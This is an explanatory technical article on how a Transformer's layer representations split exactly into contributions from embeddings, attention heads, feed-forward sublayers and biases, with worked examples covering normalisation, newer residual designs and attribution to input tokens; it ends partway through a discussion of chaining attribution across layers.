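# Linear decompositions of Transformer representations, and what the norms and directions of their parts can explain

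## Why can a Transformer's layer representation be written as a sum?

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer, then predicts the next token from the last list. The list for a token position at a given depth is the representation of that position. In the standard design, part of the network makes each revision by computing a new list and adding it to the old one. A representation is therefore the sum of the initial list and all the lists added to it so far, and keeping these lists separate shows exactly which part of the network added what. Researchers call such a split a linear decomposition, and they hope to use it to explain a model's behaviour.

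### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector is a list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow, so (3, 4) is an arrow that runs three steps to the right and four up. By Pythagoras' theorem, its length, or norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries, which is the same as laying their arrows end to end.

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so (3, 4) · (1, 2) = 3 + 8 = 11. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 11 / (5 × 2.24) = 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. A cosine of 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. The same formulas apply to vectors with more entries. The original Transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues built for translation in 2017, uses vectors with 512 entries, and large models use up to tens of thousands.

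Much of what follows relies on the fact that the dot product distributes over addition: (a + b) · c = a · c + b · c. Multiplication by a matrix also distributes over addition.

### What the parts compute

The model first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, one per vocabulary entry, and usually adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result, called the input embedding, contains no information about the surrounding words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it" would refer to the road. The input embedding of "it" is the same in both sentences, so the layers have to add the context.

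Each layer has two sublayers, and the first consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. A head multiplies every incoming vector $x_j$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. For position $i$ it then does the following:

1. It takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key of each available position $j$ and divides by the square root of the key's dimension.
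2. It passes these scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. These are the attention weights $\alpha_{i,j}$.
3. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.
4. It multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$, which brings it back to the full width of the representation.

Steps 3 and 4 are linear once the weights are known. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to rewrite the output of a head as

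$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the matrix and constant offset that produce the values. A head's output is thus itself a sum, with one vector for each position it draws on. The rewriting had an immediate use. Earlier analyses had treated the attention weight as the measure of how much a token contributes, but a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. In BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in masked words, many heads put most of their weight on a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of that token tended to be short exactly where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled.

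The original Transformer has eight heads in each attention sublayer, each working with 64 numbers. The usual description joins their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix, which hides the fact that the heads simply add up. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it visible by cutting the matrix into one block per head:

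$$[\,r^1, r^2, \dots\,]\,W^O = r^1 W^O_1 + r^2 W^O_2 + \dots$$

Here $r^h$ is the weighted sum of values from head $h$. The right-hand side equals the left-hand side and is a sum over heads.

The second sublayer is a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

The first matrix widens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original model), ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and the second matrix narrows the vector. Each of the 2,048 numbers is a neuron. Each neuron's value multiplies one row of $W_2$, so this output is also a sum, with one term per neuron plus the constant $b_2$. But it does not split by input in the same way, because applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, whereas ReLU(2)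 + ReLU(−3) is 2. This causes most of the difficulty in tracing representations back to input tokens.

### Unrolling two layers

What turns these separate outputs into one total is the residual connection: the model adds the output of each sublayer to that sublayer's input instead of replacing it. Take a model with two layers and leave normalisation aside for the moment. Write $x_0$ for the embedding at some position, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for what the two attention sublayers add there, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ for what the two feed-forward sublayers add. Then

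- after the first attention sublayer the representation is $x_0 + a_1$;
- after the first feed-forward sublayer it is $x_0 + a_1 + m_1$;
- after the second layer it is $x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$.

If each attention sublayer has two heads, $a_1$ and $a_2$ each split in two, and the last representation becomes

$$x_2 = x_0 + h_{1,1} + h_{1,2} + m_1 + h_{2,1} + h_{2,2} + m_2 .$$

That is seven vectors, all of the same width. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. A head, a feed-forward sublayer or a single neuron is a component, and the vector it adds is its contribution. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its sum has 157 terms: 144 from heads, 12 from feed-forward sublayers and one from the embedding, not counting the biases (the constant offsets).

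The terms in the sum depend on one another. The model computes $m_1$ from $x_0 + a_1$, and it computes $a_2$ from everything before it, so changing one early head alters most of the later terms. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) give this warning about their decomposition of BERT in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. The sum correctly describes one finished pass through the model, but it does not imply that removing one of the seven terms would leave the other six unchanged.

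### From the last representation to a prediction

To predict a token, the model computes the dot product of the last representation with an output vector for each entry in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the dot product distributes over addition, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each contribution.

For example, suppose that a toy model has two-number representations, one head and one feed-forward sublayer, and that the output vector of the token "tired" is (0, 1).

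| Contribution | Vector | Length | Cosine with the total | Part of the logit of "tired" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Attention head | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Feed-forward sublayer | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The embedding is the longest contribution but adds nothing to this logit. The head and the feed-forward sublayer add equal amounts to it, although their angles to the total are quite different. For a token with the output vector (1, 0), the embedding adds 3 to the logit, the head adds 1, and the feed-forward sublayer subtracts 1.

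In a trained model, some of these terms have a recognisable function. Elhage and colleagues start from a model with no layers, which passes the embedding straight to the output vectors. This model can use only the current token, so at best it approximates how often one token follows another. The same direct path is one of the terms in every larger model, where it often seems to help predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which general rules of grammar do not cover.

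### Layer normalisation

Real Transformers also rescale their vectors, to keep the numbers in a range that suits training. The common operation is layer normalisation. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries,

$$\text{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors. With $\gamma$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0, (2, 2, 6, 6) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). Many recent models use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root of the average squared entry.

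Dividing by a number preserves a sum, since (a + b)/σ = a/σ + b/σ. But normalisation computes σ from the whole vector, so changing one part can rescale all the others. For example, (2, 2, 6, 6) is the sum of a = (2, 2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 6, 6). After division by σ = 2, the part due to b is (0, 0, 3, 3). If a becomes (−6, −6, 0, 0), the total is (−6, −6, 6, 6) and σ rises to 6, so the part due to b shrinks to (0, 0, 1, 1) even though b has not changed.

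How much this matters for the sum depends on where the normalisation sits. Writing $F$ for the sublayer, there are two common arrangements:

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{\text{new}} = \text{LN}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{\text{new}} = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$$

The original translation Transformer and BERT are post-norm. In BERT's base version, the embedding passes through a normalisation after each of the 24 sublayers, and each normalisation rescales everything accumulated so far. The representation is still an exact sum, but each term is multiplied by a series of scaling factors, which the full derivation has to include. In a pre-norm model, each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the running total, and the total itself is not rescaled. The plain sum from the two-layer example therefore holds unchanged, and only one more normalisation comes between the last representation and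 the logits.

The field moved to pre-norm because pre-norm models are easier to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that in a freshly initialised post-norm model, the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, are large near the output. Training therefore has to begin with very small steps, called warm-up. On German-to-English translation, the paper's post-norm model scored 8.45 without warm-up and around 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Pre-norm models reached comparable results with no warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard, and the pre-norm setting of *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) covers most current decoders, which produce text from left to right.

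Some recent Transformer designs replace plain addition. Hyper-Connections keep several residual streams side by side. Each sublayer takes in a learned mixture of them and adds scaled copies of its output to all of them. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent large language models use a variant of this scheme. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models use another variant, which limits how the streams may mix in order to keep the signal stable. Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team described in *Depth Memory* (2026), feeds each layer a weighted sum of all earlier layer outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. In all of these designs, the representation can still be written as a sum, because sublayer outputs combine linearly once the mixing weights for a given input are fixed. But those weights then need explaining too. *Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang,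 Lu and colleagues, 2026) still takes the pre-norm rule with its single stream as the baseline that such designs modify.

### An exact sum and an open question

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the additive view to attention in 2020. A year later, Elhage and colleagues extended it to whole models, but only small ones with at most two layers and mostly without feed-forward sublayers. They set aside biases and layer normalisation, and did not claim that the idea was new. Later work still uses their framing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that explains models by their internal computations, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expand the residual stream into the same sum and leave out normalisation for much the same reasons. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from this sum when they search for the heads and neurons that make a model follow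 instructions.

The sum follows from the architecture, so it holds for every Transformer with residual connections, even one with random weights. By itself, it therefore explains little about a model's behaviour. Any explanation has to come from the sizes and directions of the terms, and how these change with the input. Since each term has hundreds or thousands of entries, researchers usually summarize it with one or two numbers, such as its length relative to the total and its cosine with the total.

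In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) asked whether such numbers explain how models behave in practice. They came to doubt it after experiments with translation models, in which the numbers varied widely between training runs. They reasoned that if the numbers did explain behaviour, they should differ between models trained on different data, but not between models that differ only in their random starting point. The numbers should also change when someone uses the same model in a different way. And wherever one model translates better than another, their geometry should differ in a consistent way.

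## How is the sum divided exactly among attention heads, feed-forward sublayers and biases?

To measure the terms of the sum, one first has to write each of them down, together with every rescaling that it goes through. Mickus and colleagues did this for BERT in 2022, with four terms for each token position:

$$e = i + h + f + c .$$

Here $e$ is the final representation. The term $i$ comes from the input embedding, $h$ from all the attention sublayers together and $f$ from all the feed-forward sublayers, while $c$ collects the biases and some corrections from the normalisations. The derivation would take one line for a pre-norm model, but BERT is post-norm, so most of it consists of tracking the repeated rescalings.

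### Deriving the four terms

Take a post-norm model with $L$ layers and number its $K = 2L$ sublayers in order, so that the odd ones are attention and the even ones feed-forward. Sublayer $k$ receives the vector $x_{k-1}$ and computes an output $S_k$. The model then adds the two and normalises:

$$x_k = \gamma_k \odot \frac{x_{k-1} + S_k - \mu_k \mathbf{1}}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k .$$

The symbols for the normalisation are the same as before, with $k$ marking the sublayer, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

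Once the model has processed a sentence, $\sigma_k$ is an ordinary number. The normalisation then just multiplies each entry by a known factor and adds constants. Writing $r_k = \gamma_k / \sigma_k$ for that factor gives

$$x_k = r_k \odot x_{k-1} + r_k \odot S_k - \mu_k r_k + \beta_k .$$

The next sublayer treats the whole of $x_k$ in the same way, so everything already in the sum picks up the factor $r_{k+1}$, then $r_{k+2}$, and so on. By the end, the vector that sublayer $k$ added carries the factor

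$$P_k = r_k \odot r_{k+1} \odot \dots \odot r_K = \frac{\gamma_k \odot \dots \odot \gamma_K}{\sigma_k \cdots \sigma_K} .$$

It remains to separate the biases from the rest of each sublayer's output. A feed-forward sublayer adds its output bias last, so one can simply subtract it. In an attention head, every value vector contains the same bias $b^V$, and the attention weights sum to 1. The weighted average therefore contains $b^V$ exactly once, whatever the weights are, and the output matrix turns it into another constant. Let $\tilde h_l$ and $\tilde f_l$ be the outputs of the two sublayers of layer $l$ without these constants, and let $b_k$ be the constant part of sublayer $k$. The four terms are then

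$$i = P_1 \odot x_0, \qquad h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} P_{2l-1} \odot \tilde h_l, \qquad f = \sum_{l=1}^{L} P_{2l} \odot \tilde f_l ,$$

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ P_k \odot (b_k - \mu_k \mathbf{1}) + P_{k+1} \odot \beta_k \Big],$$

where $P_{K+1}$ is a vector of ones. BERT has one more normalisation directly after the embedding, which adds one more factor to $i$ and a little more to $c$. Stopping at an earlier normalisation gives the same four terms for any intermediate layer.

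The factors differ a good deal between sublayers. In BERT's base version, the output of the first attention sublayer passes through 24 normalisations and the output of the last feed-forward sublayer through only one. Within each layer, the attention output passes through one more normalisation than the feed-forward output. Mickus and colleagues think this probably affects how large $h$ and $f$ are.

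### One layer in numbers

Consider a model with a single layer and four-number representations. All gains are 1 and all normalisation biases are 0. Suppose that at some position

- the embedding is $x_0 = (3, 1, 2, 4)$;
- the attention sublayer outputs $\tilde h = (-1, 1, 4, 1)$ plus a constant $(0, 0, 0, 1)$;
- the feed-forward sublayer outputs $\tilde f = (0, 3, 2, -2)$ plus a constant $(0, 1, 0, 0)$.

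The embedding and the attention output add up to (2, 2, 6, 6), which has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so the first normalisation gives (−1, −1, 1, 1). Adding the feed-forward output gives (−1, 3, 3, −1), which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The second normalisation then gives the final representation, (−1, 1, 1, −1).

Now the four terms. The embedding and the attention output went through both normalisations, so the model has divided them by 2 × 2 = 4. It has divided the feed-forward output by 2 only. Hence

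- $i = x_0/4 = (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 1)$
- $h = \tilde h/4 = (-0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25)$
- $f = \tilde f/2 = (0, 1.5, 1, -1)$

The last term, $c$, combines the constants and the subtracted means, with the same divisors. The first normalisation contributes ((0, 0, 0, 1) − 4)/4 = (−1, −1, −1, −0.75), and the second contributes ((0, 1, 0, 0) − 1)/2 = (−0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5). Their sum is $c = (-1.5, -1, -1.5, -1.25)$. The four vectors add up to (−1, 1, 1, −1), as they should.

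### Where the biases and means go

In this example, $c$ is the longest of the four terms, longer even than the total. That is mostly a matter of bookkeeping. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the first mean of 4 consists of 2.5 from the embedding, 1.25 from the attention output and 0.25 from the constant. One can just as well charge each vector for its own part of the mean, by subtracting that part before dividing. The terms still add up to the same representation, but their lengths change:

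| Term | All means in $c$ | Length | Each vector minus its own mean (rounded) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 1.37 | (0.13, −0.38, −0.13, 0.38) | 0.56 |
| $h$ | (−0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25) | 1.09 | (−0.56, −0.06, 0.69, −0.06) | 0.89 |
| $f$ | (0, 1.5, 1, −1) | 2.06 | (−0.38, 1.13, 0.63, −1.38) | 1.92 |
| $c$ | (−1.5, −1, −1.5, −1.25) | 2.66 | (−0.19, 0.31, −0.19, 0.06) | 0.41 |
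| $e$ | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 |

The bias term goes from longest to shortest when the terms are regrouped, although the model has not changed. A statement about how much of a representation "comes from the biases" therefore needs to specify the grouping.

The placement of the value bias is also a choice. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it inside the vector that each head takes from a position, while Mickus and colleagues moved it to $c$. The bias before the nonlinearity in a feed-forward sublayer has to stay in $f$, because it affects which neurons are active. The term $i$ combines the embeddings of the word, its position and, in BERT, its text segment. All three are multiplied by the same factor, so $i$ can be split into them exactly.

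The term $c$ is always a combination of the same fixed vectors, because the biases and gains are the same for every input and only the means and standard deviations vary. In BERT's base version, whose representations have 768 entries, there are at most 50 of these vectors. Mickus and colleagues did not expect $c$ to mean much and regarded it as a side effect of the architecture.

### The pre-norm version

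In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the running total until the final normalisation. With $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now belonging to that one normalisation,

$$e = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} \odot \Big( x_0 + \sum_{l} \tilde h_l + \sum_{l} \tilde f_l + \sum_k b_k - \mu \mathbf{1} \Big) + \beta .$$

In a pre-norm model, every contribution gets the same factor $\gamma/\sigma$. If the model added the vectors from the example, the total would be (2, 6, 8, 4), with a standard deviation of about 2.24, and the model would divide the embedding, attention output and feed-forward output each by 2.24. Apart from the effect of the gain, comparing their lengths therefore compares what the sublayers originally wrote. In a post-norm model, the comparison also depends on where each sublayer sits in the network. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean $\mu$, so $c$ is zero if the model also has no biases.

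### Single heads, positions and neurons

The attention term is a sum over layers, and each layer's part is a sum over heads and over the positions that the heads draw on. For position $t$, with $\alpha_{l,n,t,j}$ as the weight that head $n$ of layer $l$ gives to position $j$,

$$\tilde h_{l,t} = \sum_{n} \sum_{j} \alpha_{l,n,t,j}\; x_{l,j}\, W^V_{l,n} W^O_{l,n} ,$$

where $x_{l,j}$ is the vector at position $j$ that enters the attention sublayer. In the example, suppose there is one head, which puts a weight of 0.75 on one position and 0.25 on another, and that the two matrices turn the vectors at those positions into (−2, 0, 4, 0) and (2, 4, 4, 4). The positions then contribute (−1.5, 0, 3, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1, 1), which add up to $\tilde h$. Dividing both by 4 gives their parts of $h$. For a 20-token sentence in BERT's base version, $h$ splits in this way into 144 × 20 = 2,880 vectors for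 each position. These belong to positions, though, and after the first layer the vector at a position already contains material from other tokens.

The feed-forward term splits by neuron. With $a_n$ for a neuron's activation and $w_n$ for its output vector (its row of the second matrix), the split is

$$\tilde f_l = \sum_n a_n w_n .$$

The vector $\tilde f = (0, 3, 2, -2)$ could come from one neuron with activation 2 and output vector (0, 1, 1, −1), and another with activation 1 and output vector (0, 1, 0, 0). In a ReLU network, a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing. The split holds for any nonlinearity. In many current models, $a_n$ is the product of two numbers, one of which gates the other.

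In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the split to look for neurons that matter for one domain, such as code or mathematics. They also applied it to attention by treating each entry of the joined head outputs as a neuron with its own column of the output matrix. For each neuron, they measured how far its vector extends in the direction of the whole sublayer's output. These numbers sum to the length of that output, apart from a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. The scoring needs only an ordinary pass through the model, and it took roughly a hundredth of the computation of the gradient-based methods they compared it with.

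Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks (the experts), add one more level to the sum. A small network called a router selects the experts and assigns them weights, and the sublayer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. A neuron's contribution is therefore its activation times its output vector times its expert's weight. Neurons in unselected experts contribute nothing.

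### How exact is "exact"?

Mickus and colleagues added up the four terms, and the sum matched the vectors that BERT produced to within $10^{-7}$ in each entry. The usual 32-bit numbers keep around seven significant digits, so rounding alone causes differences of this size.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) includes a similar check in its study of how fourteen small language models represent whether a statement is true. For each layer, the program subtracts the representation before the layer from the one after it, and compares the difference with the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. The median relative error was again about $10^{-7}$. Vicidomini used the median because some layers add almost nothing, and dividing by a difference close to zero makes the relative error very large.

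The same check fails in lower precision, even though the decomposition is still correct, because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses most of the digits of their difference. This is called cancellation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for running large models, neighbouring representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If an entry of the representation goes from 300 to 300.6, both values round to 300, and the computed change is 0 instead of 0.6. Vicidomini therefore ran the decompositions in 32-bit precision and used bfloat16 only for reading out representations.

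A large error in this check can mean that one has recorded the wrong vectors. Google's Gemma-2 models (2024) apply an extra normalisation to each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. When Vicidomini recorded the outputs before this normalisation, which works for Qwen and Llama models, the median relative error was 0.94. Recording them after it reduced the error to $8 \times 10^{-8}$. The extra normalisation also changes the split by neuron, because the model divides each neuron's vector by the size of the whole sublayer's output.

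The check also passed on mixture-of-experts models. The sum also covers Phi-2, a 2023 Microsoft model whose attention and feed-forward sublayers run in parallel on the same input. In most models, the feed-forward sublayer receives the representation plus the attention output. Phi-2 never produces this intermediate state, though one can still compute it.

### Why the terms depend on one another

The decomposition treats the standard deviations, attention weights and activations from a single run as fixed, although they all depend on the outputs of earlier components.

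In the one-layer example, subtracting the attention term from the sum leaves $e - h = (-0.75, 0.75, 0, -1.25)$. If we instead set $\tilde h$ to zero inside the model and run it again, the first normalisation receives (3, 1, 2, 5), whose standard deviation is 1.48 instead of 2, so it shrinks the embedding less. The feed-forward sublayer also receives a different input and would normally produce a different output. Even if its output stayed the same, the second standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1.27, and the final representation would be (−0.66, 1.43, 0.39, −1.17). The second entry is almost twice the value obtained by subtraction.

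Besides warning about this dependence, Mickus and colleagues mention some evidence that the layers work somewhat independently in practice. Other researchers had found that BERT's layers tolerate some reordering, and that one can insert small additional modules between sublayers. These findings make it more reasonable to describe a sublayer by what it adds. However, this independence is an observation about trained models that the algebra does not guarantee, so one has to measure how well a term predicts the effect of removing its component.

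### When each sublayer gets its own mixture

So far, we have assumed that every sublayer output enters the sum once and that every later sublayer receives the same running total. This is not true of some large models released in 2026.

In a plain pre-norm model, each output has a weight of 1, so the total tends to grow with depth, and later layers have to write larger vectors to have much influence. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot defines the weighted sum that replaces the running total. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the sublayer outputs so far. Sublayer $l$ receives

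$$x_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \operatorname{softmax}_i \big( q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i) \big),$$

where $q_l$ is a learned vector that belongs to sublayer $l$. The weights sum to 1. The vector $q_l$ is the same for all tokens, but the outputs $v_i$ are not, so the weights vary from token to token.

Suppose three outputs are at right angles to one another: an embedding (4, 0, 0), an attention output (0, 4, 0) and a feed-forward output (0, 0, 4). Two later sublayers, A and B, read them with different weights. B comes after A and could also read A's output, but its weight on that output is close to zero.

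| Reader | Weights on the three outputs | Vector received | Length of the attention part ÷ length of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B in a plain pre-norm model | 1, 1, 1 | (4, 4, 4) | 0.58 |
| A with Attention Residuals | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.41 |
| B with Attention Residuals | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | (0.4, 3.2, 0.4) | 0.98 |

The attention sublayer's single output vector is a modest part of what A receives but nearly all of what B receives. We can therefore no longer state a component's share of the representation without specifying which part of the model receives it. For the model's prediction, the obvious choice is the output layer, which has its own set of weights. The logits still split exactly, with those weights as extra factors.

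The weights also create a new dependence between terms. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, works out how training signals flow back through one such weighted average, and the same calculation applies in the forward direction. If output $v_i$ changes slightly, by $\Delta v_i$, and its score inside the softmax changes by $\Delta z_i$ as a result, then the reader's input changes by approximately

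$$\Delta x \approx \alpha_i\, \Delta v_i + \alpha_i\, \Delta z_i\, (v_i - x) .$$

The first part is the change scaled by its weight. The second part arises because the change also alters the reader's weight on $v_i$, and therefore the weights on all the other outputs. In Su's version of the design, the scores depend only on the last entries of each output, for instance the last 128 of 1,024. A change confined to the other entries doesn't affect the weights, so the second part is zero.

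Storing every output separately takes a lot of memory, so large models group the outputs into blocks. Within a block, the model adds outputs with a weight of 1, as usual, and it applies the learned weights only to the block totals. Any later component therefore gives two heads in the same finished block the same weight. According to Su, Moonshot's Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks, so a sublayer combines at most nine vectors. Moonshot released the K3 weights on July 27, 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In November, Yandex released another open model that uses Attention Residuals, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

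The factors depend heavily on which vectors the weights apply to. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes the original design as an average over running totals, whereas the Kimi report defines it over separate outputs or block totals. With running totals, each output is included in every later total, so its factor is the sum of those totals' weights. Reader A's weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would give the embedding a factor of 1, the attention output 0.5 and the feed-forward output 0.25. Luo and colleagues reimplemented the design in this form and found that it did worse than plain addition in their larger models, a result that may not carry over to the Kimi version. Their proposal keeps the ordinary sum and adds a weighted average of the separate outputs, so each output has a factor of $1 + \alpha_{i \to l}$. In the example, the attention output's part would then be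 0.54 of the length for A and 0.76 for B, so the two readers would differ much less.

### Several streams side by side

Hyper-connections, with their several residual streams, lead to the same situation by another route. Between sublayers, a small matrix also mixes the streams. Collect the weights with which sublayer $i$ writes to the streams in a vector $w_i$ and the weights with which sublayer $l$ reads from them in a vector $p_l$, and call the mixing matrices $M$. Unrolling the updates shows that output $v_i$ reaches sublayer $l$ multiplied by the single number

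$$w_i^{\top} M_{i+1} M_{i+2} \cdots M_{l-1}\, p_l .$$

The output keeps its direction, and only its size and possibly its sign depend on which later sublayer reads it. Suppose there are two streams and a sublayer writes its output to them with weights 1 and 0.5. The next mixing step keeps 75% of each stream and exchanges the other 25%, so the weights become 0.875 and 0.625. A later sublayer then gets the output multiplied by 0.875 if it reads only stream one, or by 0.625 if it reads only stream two.

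In this example, the amounts sum to 1.5 both before and after mixing. *mHC* (2025) enforces this by requiring that each mixing matrix has no negative entries and that every row and column sums to 1. A product of such matrices has the same property, so even after many layers the mixing can only even out a contribution between the streams, without changing its total. With one stream, the only such matrix is the number 1, so the stream passes through unchanged, as in an ordinary residual connection. DeepSeek-V4 uses this design, and so does GLM-5.3-Flash, with four streams, according to Raschka. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a modified version, points out that write weights above 1 in the original can still amplify sublayer outputs repeatedly over successive layers.

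*Depth Memory* puts these designs into a common notation and adds one called Linear Depth Memory, which keeps the ordinary residual stream and a separate memory of earlier outputs. In its simplest form, the model stores each output under a key $k_i$, and sublayer $l$ looks it up with a query $q_l$. All the designs then differ only in the factor with which output $i$ reaches sublayer $l$:

| Design | Factor on output $i$ for reader $l$ |
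|---|---|
| Plain pre-norm | 1 |
| Attention Residuals | $\alpha_{i \to l}$ |
| Delta Attention Residuals | $1 + \alpha_{i \to l}$ |
| Hyper-connections | $w_i^{\top} M_{i+1} \cdots M_{l-1}\, p_l$ |
| Linear Depth Memory (simplest form) | $1 + k_i \cdot q_l$ |

Vicidomini's check needs a small change for these models, because the difference between the inputs of two successive layers no longer equals the sum of the sublayer outputs between them. One has to record the factors along with the outputs, compute the weighted sum for each component, and compare it with that component's actual input.

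## How can the same vector be divided among the input tokens?

The component-wise split shows which part of the network produced each term. But someone asking why a model rated a film review as negative usually wants to know which words were responsible. This requires tracing every term back through the layers to the input embeddings.

Attention, residual connections and normalisation all act on a sum term by term if the attention weights and standard deviations are held fixed at their values from a finished run. For example, if the vector at some position is the sum of a part from "not" and a part from "good", an attention head that reads this position transforms the two parts separately. But a feed-forward sublayer mixes the parts, because its activation function acts on their sum.

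### Are feed-forward sublayers nearly linear?

The problem would be minor if trained feed-forward sublayers behaved almost linearly. They could, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and GELU, the smoother function that BERT uses, nearly does so for large positive numbers. A sublayer whose neurons mostly stayed in that range would act almost like a single matrix.

In 2022, Mickus and colleagues tested whether a linear map could replace BERT's feed-forward sublayers. They ran 10,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament through BERT base, which produced almost 900,000 token vectors. For each sublayer, they fitted the linear map that best predicted its output from its input. Depending on the layer, this map left 30 to 60% of the variance in the output unexplained. The nonlinearity therefore affects the output substantially, and no fixed matrix can replace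 the sublayer on all inputs. A different matrix for each input could still work, and several later methods rely on this.

### Attention weight times vector length

The earliest of these methods avoid the problem by looking only at attention. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring what position $j$ contributes to a head's output by the length $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector $f(x_j)$. In BERT, the separator token had short transformed vectors, and those of common words also tended to be shorter than those of rare words (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length). The attention weights were almost uncorrelated with word frequency (0.06).

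The test of this measure used German-to-English translation models trained from five random starting points. Each English word was paired with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector, and the pairs were compared with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

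These figures pair each German word with the English word the model was taking as input. Pairing it instead with the word the model was about to produce gave much higher errors, 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for lengths. Lengths gave lower errors than weights with both pairings. However, the test measures agreement with correct word alignments, and a model could use other words when it translates.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the whole attention block, including the residual connection and the normalisation. They added up everything that a position receives from other positions in a vector $c_i$, and everything that comes from its own previous vector in $o_i$. The context-mixing ratio is then

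$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert o_i \rVert} .$$

On Wikipedia text, the average ratio in BERT-base was 18.8%. It would have been 97.1% if computed from attention weights alone, and 85.2% if computed from weighted lengths without the residual connection. Measured by length, most of what a position contains after an attention block is therefore what it contained before. Kobayashi and colleagues note that this fits earlier reports that discarding BERT's learned attention patterns does little harm. Their split is exact, but it covers one block at a time and stops before the feed-forward sublayer.

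### Chaining the layers

Extending the division from one block to a whole model requires accounting for the mixtures of tokens that later layers read. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed a simple method for this, called attention rollout. It makes a table for each layer of the share that each position gets from every other position, then multiplies the tables. If position 1 gets 80% from position 2 in the second layer, and position 2 got 50% from token A in the first, this path gives A a 40% share of position 1. A's total share is the sum over all such paths.

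Two methods from 2022 kept the multiplication but replaced the attention weights with better shares. Neither analysed the feed-forward sublayers. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) computed the shares from vector lengths after each layer's second normalisation. The feed-forward output still affects these lengths slightly, because it changes the standard deviation by which the model divides.

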